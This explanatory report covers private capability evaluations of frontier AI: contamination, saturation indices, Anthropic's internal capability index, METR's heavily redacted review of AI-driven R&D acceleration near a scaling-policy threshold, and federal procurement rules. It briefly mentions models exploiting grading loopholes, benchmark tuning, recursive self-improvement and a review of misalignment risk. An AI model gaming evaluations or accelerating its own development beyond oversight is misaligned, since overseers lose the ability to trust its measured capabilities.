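# How private evaluations of frontier AI affect buyers, regulators and independent researchers

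## Why the most revealing tests of AI capability are kept private

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, not how it usually behaves or how safe it is. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The companies that build them run capability evaluations throughout development, as do universities, testing firms and government institutes. Others then act on the scores, such as a hospital choosing between two products, a government deciding whether a new model needs extra safeguards before release, or a researcher estimating how fast the technology is moving.

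For years the most important tests were public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with published scores. Outsiders could run these tests or at least inspect them. The best models now get nearly everything right on many of them, so developers have turned to harder tests of their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tracks them on an internal capability index. In internal evaluations like these, the developer keeps the tasks, the method or the results private, and everyone else sees a summary or nothing.

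### What a capability evaluation consists of

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the usual procedure as a variety of structured tests in one domain, followed by analysis of the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, names the parts. A task is one problem for the model, with a rule for what counts as solving it. Testers call each attempt a trial, and they run several because a model's answers vary between runs. A grader scores each attempt and may be a program that checks whether code works, a second model that compares the answer with a rubric, or a human expert.

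Many current tests concern agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. An agent's score depends heavily on the harness, which is the software around the model during a test, including its tools, memory and budget, so the score reflects both the model and the harness. Anthropic reports that harness design substantially affects how well its models do on long coding jobs. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, leaves agent tests to other guides because they raise extra questions about reliability, harness design and how testers set up the closed computing environment.

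A reported score also depends on the scoring rule. If a model succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task, its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, as Anthropic calculates in the guide. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. A developer could honestly report any of these three figures, and a reader who does not know the rule cannot compare the result with another developer's.

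To find out the most a model can do, testers need better prompts, better tools, longer reasoning and more attempts. A low score after little effort is weak evidence of the model's limits. A low score can also result from a faulty test. Anthropic's guide warns that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of 100 trials, the task is usually broken. It also describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the grader marked it as a failure. Someone would have to read the transcript to discover this, because the percentage score doesn't show it.

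### What a system card reports

Outsiders learn most of what they know about a developer's tests of a model from its system card, or "model card", which the developer usually publishes when it releases the model. These cards can be long. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted 122 pages in the card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, including 36 on evaluations of severe risks and two on evaluations by outsiders.

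Even long reports can leave out details that readers need to check the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, against a common reporting standard, and found that each gave useful details that the other two left out. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that readers be told who did the testing, what it covered, what methods were used, what access the testers had to the model, how the integrity of the process was protected, and who reviewed the findings. Developers disclose even less about agents. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the agents in a survey of deployed products had their own system card, although 13 showed "frontier levels" of autonomy.

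*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, concluded that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest results in that card. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or proprietary methods, some on very large amounts of computing power, and some on settings that customers cannot buy. Simula adds that this is common across the industry, and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how it compares models.

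### Four things that can be private

"Private evaluation" can mean several quite different arrangements, depending on what somebody is withholding and from whom.

Evaluators can keep test tasks secret, as a "held-out test set", so that models cannot have trained on them. Organisations other than AI developers can also hold these sets. Defense One (2026) describes a voluntary programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that gives models "blind" data, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

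Test builders can keep a test's design private, including what skill the test is meant to measure, how they chose the tasks, and what evidence links a high score to that skill. If a developer publishes only "62% on our internal research suite", readers know the result but cannot tell what it measures.

The results can be private even when everybody knows that a test took place. The model can also be private, either because the developer has not released it or because it ran with a budget or settings that the public version lacks. An outsider could not repeat a test of such a model, even with every task.

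MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent audit in which the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini without showing Google its questions or seeing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both entered a sealed computing environment in encrypted form, and the environment ran code that the two sides had approved beforehand. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, and it gave Google a confidential report, so the public knows the method but not the score. This was a safety test, but the technique is not limited to safety. An older platform, *TRUCE* (2024), offers five ways to run a private test on a private model: trust the model's owner with the tasks, trust the tasks' owner with the model, trust a third party with both, use secure hardware, or use cryptography. Outside testing is therefore technically possible even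 when both the tasks and the model are private. An ordinary internal evaluation uses none of these arrangements because one company holds the tasks, the model and the results.

### Contamination, and the case for hiding the tasks

The standard argument for secrecy is that the tasks or answers from a public test can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, a problem called contamination. Developers train models on much of the internet, where public benchmarks appear, often with worked solutions. In one well-known check, GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. The older problems had been online long enough for the model to have memorised them.

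Keeping a test unpublished does not rule out contamination, although a session page of the machine-learning conference ICLR says it makes contamination "impossible by design". To test a commercial model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer can log them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, compares this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A teenager who takes the SAT forgets most of the questions and tells few people about the rest, whereas a developer that logs the questions has a perfect copy after one test. Hidden tasks therefore need constant replacement.

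Truong and colleagues divide a benchmark into content (the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key, and the formula that combines the marks) and design (the skill the test is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). They propose hiding the content and publishing the design. The SAT comes close to this, since the College Board guards its questions but publishes test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. NIST's long-running face-recognition tests also come close, with secret images, published protocols and detailed public reports of each vendor's errors. Stanford's HELM project publishes everything, including its questions, which leaves it open to contamination. SEAL, a set of leaderboards from the data company Scale AI, hides its questions and much of the detail of its design. Scale also sells training data to developers,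 which gives outsiders a reason to wonder whose models the questions suit.

Economic theory supports some secrecy in testing, though under assumptions that can be disputed. In one model, a company that does not know which measures will count has to spread its effort over all of them instead of preparing for just one. In other models secrecy backfires, for instance because the examiner misjudges what those being tested believe about the test.

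The SAT analogy fits internal evaluations poorly because the developer is testing its own model, whereas the College Board doesn't take the SAT. Hiding tasks guards against contamination when they are hidden from the developer. When the developer holds the tasks, secrecy still helps by keeping them off the web and out of the next crawl of training data. But it doesn't stop the developer's staff from tuning a model, deliberately or unintentionally over time, towards a test they run every week. Since the design is usually private too, outsiders get neither half of what Truong and colleagues recommend.

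### Saturation

Even an uncontaminated benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months", and Anthropic notes that scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in a year.

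In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is by comparing the top five models on each of 60 widely used text-based benchmarks. Their definition requires the top models to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnation. The models then have similar scores, perhaps well short of full marks, and a new kind of model may still open a gap.

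Akhtar and colleagues measure a benchmark's saturation by dividing the score gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If this ratio is *R*, the saturation index is exp(−*R*²), which approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the noise. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and the index is 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions, the top five spread over 11.4 points, and the index is 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or above, which the researchers count as high saturation, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or above.

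The "nearly half" figure is less firm than it looks. The formula uses the square root of the number of questions, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the comparison, so Math-500 counts as having about 22 questions. With the real 500, its index drops to about 0.14, which would be "low". Akhtar and colleagues ran this check across the whole set and report that the order of the benchmarks hardly changes (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stay in the same band. The count also includes some benchmarks where scores have stalled below the maximum, because they treat the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, for example, gets an index of 0.99 although its top models score around 79%.

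Across the 60 benchmarks studied, public and private ones had saturated to a similar degree, which is awkward for defenders of secrecy. Only four were private, though, so the comparison could easily miss a real difference. Still, there is a simple reason to expect the result. Keeping a question secret keeps its answer out of the training data but doesn't make the question harder, so scores still rise as models improve. Saturation was most consistently associated with greater age and fewer questions. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age.

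*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks under different disclosure rules. By its own gap measure, moving from fully public to fully private tests helped on 10 benchmarks and hurt on three (instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning). But the private tests also weighted skills somewhat differently from the public ones. When the private tests kept the public weights and only the reporting was private, each benchmark got worse in 40% to 70% of the runs, about what chance would give. The benefit seems to have come from weighting skills differently, and secrecy alone did little.

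A developer that wants to tell its newest models apart has to keep making new, hard tests. Anthropic's guide recommends that a capability evaluation start with a low pass rate, and that tasks "graduate" into routine checks that nothing has broken once the pass rate is high. The tests that still distinguish between models are therefore the most recent ones, and many of them are held by the teams that needed them. This has already happened with tests of hacking skill. David Slater of the security company Armadin told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that by late 2025 his company considered the public benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so he is not a neutral source.

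### A worked example

Suppose a developer sells an older model, A, and has just finished a newer one, B. On a public benchmark of 200 tasks A scores 95% and B scores 96%, or 190 tasks against 192. The standard error of the difference, using the plain number of tasks, is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200 + 0.96 × 0.04 / 200) ≈ 0.021,

or about 2 points. By the usual 95% convention the gap would have to be about 4 points before anyone should believe in it. Comparing the models task by task does not rescue the result. Even if B solved everything that A solved and two tasks more, that amounts to two coins landing the same way up, which happens half the time. To establish a real one-point difference at this level would take something like 3,300 tasks. Better statistics help at the margin. NIST, working with 22 models and three popular benchmarks, showed that modelling the difficulty of each question gives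 more efficient estimates of uncertainty. No method can extract a ranking from tasks that both models solve.

The developer also has an internal test of 200 harder tasks, on which A scores 31% and B scores 62%. The standard error of the gap is larger here, about 4.7 points, because scores vary more in the middle of the scale. But the 31-point gap is more than six times that, so even 50 tasks would have been enough to tell A and B apart.

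Suppose model B costs 50% more per task than model A. The two score equally on the public test, so a buyer relying on that result would sensibly choose A. On the internal test, A solves 31% of tasks and B solves 62%. If A costs 1 unit per task attempted, it costs 1/0.31 ≈ 3.2 units per task *solved*, while B costs 1.5/0.62 ≈ 2.4, so B is cheaper. B is therefore the better purchase if the buyer's tasks resemble the internal ones, and A is if they resemble the public ones, but the buyer cannot find out which they resemble because the internal test's design is private.

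A regulator with only the public result would see a new model no more capable than one already on sale, and would have no reason to impose extra conditions. With the internal result, the same regulator would see that the success rate on hard tasks had doubled in one generation, and would probably want to know before release whether those tasks were related to hacking or biology. It would also want to know how many internal tests the developer ran, because a company with ten such tests can choose which one to mention.

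A researcher tracking the pace of progress would see a plateau in the public scores and a leap in the internal ones. But if B had ten times A's computing budget during the internal test, or a better harness, part of the leap would come from that advantage, and nobody could say how much without seeing the set-up. The researcher therefore couldn't use the figures to measure progress if only "31% and 62%" were published.

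### Reasons for access and reasons for secrecy

Each group's reasons for wanting access depend on the decision it has to make. Practitioners interviewed for *More than Marketing?* (2024) asked for benchmarks that match real applications and don't saturate quickly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Regulators need to predict what a model can do before the public has it. Researchers need to repeat a measurement, or at least see how it was made, before they build on it.

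Two of the three main reasons developers give for keeping tests private, security and contamination, justify withholding different parts of a test. Security is a strong reason to withhold the tasks in a hacking or weapons test, since they may contain working attacks or dangerous procedures. It is a weaker reason to withhold the test's design and weaker still for the score, although an attacker can use a score to choose which model to target. Contamination is a reason to withhold the tasks and the answer key, but not the results or a description of what the test measures.

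Engineers can use a hard test that still separates good models from better ones to learn which changes help, so a competitor who had it could improve faster. A company that worries about a race therefore has a reason to withhold the tasks, the harness, the design and possibly the results too, which is more than the other arguments for secrecy cover. This reason is also the hardest for an outsider to distinguish from ordinary commercial interest, because a company hiding an embarrassing score would give the same one.

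## Anthropic's internal capability index and METR's review of it

In November 2026 Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the details could help other developers go faster. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had spent eleven weeks estimating how much AI systems were speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). Its main measurement came from the company's internal capability index, which gives each model a single score based mostly on tests that nobody outside the company can run. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold, and METR's figure was almost exactly at that threshold.

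### From many benchmarks to one number

Anthropic took its method from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public index built by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI designed the ECI to avoid the problem of saturation by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale that covers a longer period than any single test could.

The statistics, known as item response theory, come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which is how sharply scores rise as capability grows. The formula that links them is a logistic curve:

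expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A program then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once. The table of scores can have many gaps. hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that the method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the benchmarks. Two models that were never run on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were run on both benchmarks.

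On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model at 140 on the index should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 95%. Equal steps on the index add less and less to the score, so a small change in score near the top of the benchmark corresponds to a large change on the index. Going from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.4 index points, and going from 95% to 96% corresponds to 2.3. The same effect magnifies noise near the ceiling, so a developer with hard, unsaturated tests can place its newest models more precisely than an outsider who has only the public ones.

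Pass rates alone don't show whether the step from 150 to 160 on the index is as big as the step from 130 to 140, so whoever builds the index has to assume something about how difficulty is spread over the tasks. That assumption affects everything METR did with the index, including its headline result, which is a ratio of two growth rates. Changing the scale's unit or zero point wouldn't affect the ratio, but stretching its upper end would, because recent progress would look faster even though no model had solved any more tasks.

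Epoch AI finds that the best score on the public index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic's version, the AECI, first appeared in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above its predecessors in capability. According to hugobowne's notes on that card, in *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's software and applied it to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks with the external ones, so the two scales are only loosely linked, and an AECI score is not directly comparable with a public ECI score.

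Anthropic published its internal ECI values as a chart, not as numbers, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by the statistical consultant behind abstatisticalconsulting, reads them off the plot. The consultant had to start again when Claude Opus 4.8 came out. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* quotes Anthropic's note that it used 11 evaluations for this estimate, against 25 for earlier launches. All the values on the new plot had shifted slightly, including those of older models. Re-estimating an index is normal practice, but a reader with two charts and no data cannot tell how much of a change comes from the models and how much from the choice of tests.

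The Mythos Preview card also gave growth rates, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, shows how much they depend on which model is chosen as the point where the trend changes. If that model is Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, or 1.86 times the old rate. If it is Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than four times the old rate. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the larger figure mostly reflects one unusually strong model. To find out whether Anthropic's progress had lastingly sped up, somebody needed to see later models, including those the company did not release.

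### METR's first look, in May

METR had already reviewed a weaker case, which Anthropic made in its February 2026 risk report. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D. Its evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. In May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

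Anthropic's argument also had a larger gap, because it addressed only AI that could fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up research substantially, and dangerously, long before that. METR accepted the low-risk verdict because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. It would probably have disagreed with the verdict if it had relied on the original report alone.

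METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal AI research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out, but it recommended that the company report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning.

### Eleven weeks of access

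The second investigation ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it involved about two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

METR's short list of what it saw is reproduced by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The list includes:

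- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, with sample tasks and model answers to them
- historical data on the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms and on the computing power it used for training
- headcount, and records that attribute progress to particular staff
- code output, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys of how much AI helps each team.

Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive. METR considered the two employees who worked with it most closely to be the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the speed-up. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR checked Anthropic's measurements but did not repeat them.

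Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement draws on the index, AECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that AECI scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

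The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include. It also takes the scale as given. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The public benchmark evidence is therefore compatible with both a very large acceleration and, at 1.1, almost none, so METR's confidence in roughly a doubling must come partly from the other evidence it saw.

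Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, infers that METR holds a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, since METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But that evidence may not be decisive, because METR also writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its own researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to fit it together.

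### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR confidently ruled out one ordinary explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster than before, but it did not rule out others. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them with AI help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

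In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. That can be consistent with a doubling, because faster human work doesn't shorten the time spent waiting for computers. Suppose, for illustration, that half the time between an idea and its result is human work and the other half is waiting for computers. If the human half becomes 12 times faster, the whole takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time, and results arrive only about 1.85 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Staff voted with emoji, and people are poor judges of how long their work would have taken without help, which was one of METR's complaints in May.

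An outsider could use public data to estimate roughly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argued that if each line is as good as before, all the standard economic models he tried imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about quality, since AI may simply write longer code. A researcher's output also differs from the company's rate of progress, which depends on computing power and on whether the extra experiments are informative.

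METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of significant ones. It was not confident in this conclusion, and its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, which suggests that a slightly shallower investigation could have reached a different answer. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so readers cannot trace how METR's view changed.

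### What the unreleased models change

Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that METR's report calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The public learned of one of them in August, when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release it.

The extra models raise the estimate only modestly. Mowshowitz gives about 1.7 as the figure in the system card for Haiku, Anthropic's newest small model, and attributes the rise to 1.9 to the more recent internal models. Both figures are well within METR's interval. The internal models affect the shape of the trend more. Their later scores keep climbing steeply, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single leap with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks one could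 still argue this from the public models alone.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart several ways, including once with only public models. His preferred account combines a jump at Mythos with a subsequent slope 1.63 times the earlier one, which he finds fits the data quite well. He noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 index points. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, so if he has read the chart correctly, some of the unreleased models were barely ahead of what customers could buy.

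A harder objection to answer is that AI coding assistants may not have caused Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a LessWrong thread begun in 2024) that the speed-up is visible in Epoch's public index, which includes no internal models. It looks much like OpenAI's in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. In each case the slope roughly doubled and then held steady. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's speed-up, because the assistants of 2024 were not good enough. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale training in reasoning, about a year later.

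METR's published evidence doesn't settle this. The results from internal models support a lasting change over a one-time jump, but a late arrival of reasoning training would also produce a lasting change. Separating the effect of AI from that of reasoning training requires knowing which improvements produced the gains and who or what made them. METR saw records of that kind and still thought that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but it conceded that other causes played a large role a year earlier, when the slope first changed.

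When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been artificially low, so that part of its apparent speed-up was catching up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores a worse guide to real progress. Nostalgebraist's objection, if correct, suggests a third explanation. Developers that sped up in 2024 would raise the combined group's growth rate before October 2025, making a later speed-up at Anthropic look smaller by comparison. Outsiders can test this roughly on the public index, but not on Anthropic's index, which contains most of the tests.

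### Whether the index overstates progress

Benchmark tasks have to be gradable, which favours programming and mathematics over work that takes judgement to assess. Epoch AI warns that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much as its own index suggests. Anthropic's index may favour easily graded tasks even more. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suspects that it is heavy on coding tasks for agents, partly because its scores track METR's measurements of the length of task that models can complete. He has to guess because Anthropic has not published the index's mix of tasks.

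METR shares the worry and limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks. It lists the index's focus on verifiable work among the reasons its estimate could be too high, along with non-AI causes and an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. METR also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

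A bias towards coding is less damaging for questions about AI-driven research than for other questions, because AI research involves a great deal of coding. But researchers also have to judge whether an experiment is worth running, and an index built from gradable tasks provides little evidence of that skill, even for a model that implements experiments perfectly.

### A threshold at twice the old pace

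All this matters more because Anthropic has tied a rule to it. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out capability levels that call for closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. SiliconANGLE quotes the threshold for AI research as "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates". The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that the company had updated this threshold since its previous report, and thezvi observes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new definitions are more detailed.

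In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and said it was less confident of this than before. METR had the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate there just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR did its own calculation with the private figures, and one leading indicator came out at 1.97 times the old pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

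Both descriptions of 1.97 are true. But nobody can measure this quantity to within 0.03, or even 0.3, so "not yet" implied a margin that the evidence did not support. Readers of the public report could reasonably have thought Anthropic was some distance below its threshold, when the private report showed that the company could not tell whether it had crossed it.

On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Published estimates of the speed-up had been rising in the meantime. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of at least 1.5, which was followed by 1.7 in the Haiku card and 1.9 from METR. Ajeya Cotra, who works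 at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, compared their findings with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, a doubling of the pace, depends partly on whether the rule covers the total pace or only the part that AI causes. On the central estimate the total pace has doubled, which puts Anthropic at the threshold. If AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to 1.8 times its former level, so Anthropic is probably a little below the threshold if only AI's contribution counts. The same calculation with METR's outer figures of 1.3 and 3 gives 1.24 and 2.6. The choice of baseline can shift the result by as much again. Anthropic currently chooses the definition and the baseline, holds the data, and decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

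### What Anthropic removed, and its reasons

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. METR made this disclosure at the top of the published version. It could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR concluded that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", given how much was at stake.

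Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, defended the decision the same day in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risk that METR was worried about. He promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its policy.

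The roadmap argument is serious for some of the evidence. If a training method has doubled the return on each experiment, a rival who learns of it can copy it within months, and later regulation can't undo the disclosure. The argument is less convincing for the size of the speed-up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how far METR could communicate more detailed estimates of acceleration. A rival can't do much with the knowledge that Anthropic is 1.7 or 2.3 times faster. The case for publishing estimates for separate parts of the training process is less clear, because they would show where the gains are.

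Commercial sensitivity is a broader reason for redaction, and it mattered especially in November, when Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public in what NDTV said could be the largest such offering ever. Investors and competitors would both have liked to know how durable the acceleration was. This doesn't show that the offering influenced the redactions, but there were both safety and business reasons to make them.

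Reviewers who see more sensitive material seem able to publish less of it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any of it, but removed nothing. The three reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, however, and described their review as relatively lightweight. The November team saw far more but could publish a much smaller part of it. McCandlish says the November project was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic has since promised to admit, though he cites it as a good illustration of why they are useful.

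Thezvi takes up the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and proposes that lawmakers request METR's full report. If a committee read it in confidence, that would largely meet the objection that publishing it would give rivals a roadmap. Legislators could at least learn whether the unpublished pages make a doubling look more or less likely.

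## How US federal agencies buy models on developers' evidence

METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal evidence, but a US federal agency that wants to buy a model starts with much less. Under government rules, it asks the seller for four items, and only one of them, the model card, normally contains evidence of what the model can do. The agency can get better evidence by trying models on a government platform. It can also use a contractual right to run its own tests, which provide better evidence too, but only after it has chosen a supplier.

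An agency might want an assistant to summarise case files and draft replies to letters from the public. It would publish a solicitation (a document inviting offers), compare the offers, sign a contract and use the model for several years. The developer would probably replace the model more than once in that time.

### What the agency must request

The solicitation has to follow memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued that December. The memorandum covers political neutrality and truthfulness, not capability. It carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. An LLM should answer factual questions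 truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. It should also be neutral, and its developer should not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

To check this, agencies must request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the product
- a model, system or data card
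- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Only the card contains much information about capability, and the memo does not specify closely what the card must include. Vought notes that cards often include benchmark scores and summaries of the training process and known risks. He does not require the scores, so a card with few useful ones would seem to satisfy the request. The agency's information also has whatever gaps the card has, and the agency learns no more from the card than any member of the public who downloads it.

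The memo covers any LLM that an agency procures, whatever its intended use. It exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the same rules to them where practicable. It also exempts models under free, open-source licences, but agencies should still do their own checks on these. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending those contracts. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for weak scrutiny of existing contracts and for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves.

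### What more the agency may request

An agency can ask for more if its planned use requires it, such as when members of the public will talk to the model directly. Vought lists the vendor's own bias test results and methods, and benchmark scores for bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Agencies can also ask about the standing instructions that shape the model's answers, its content filters, and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations.

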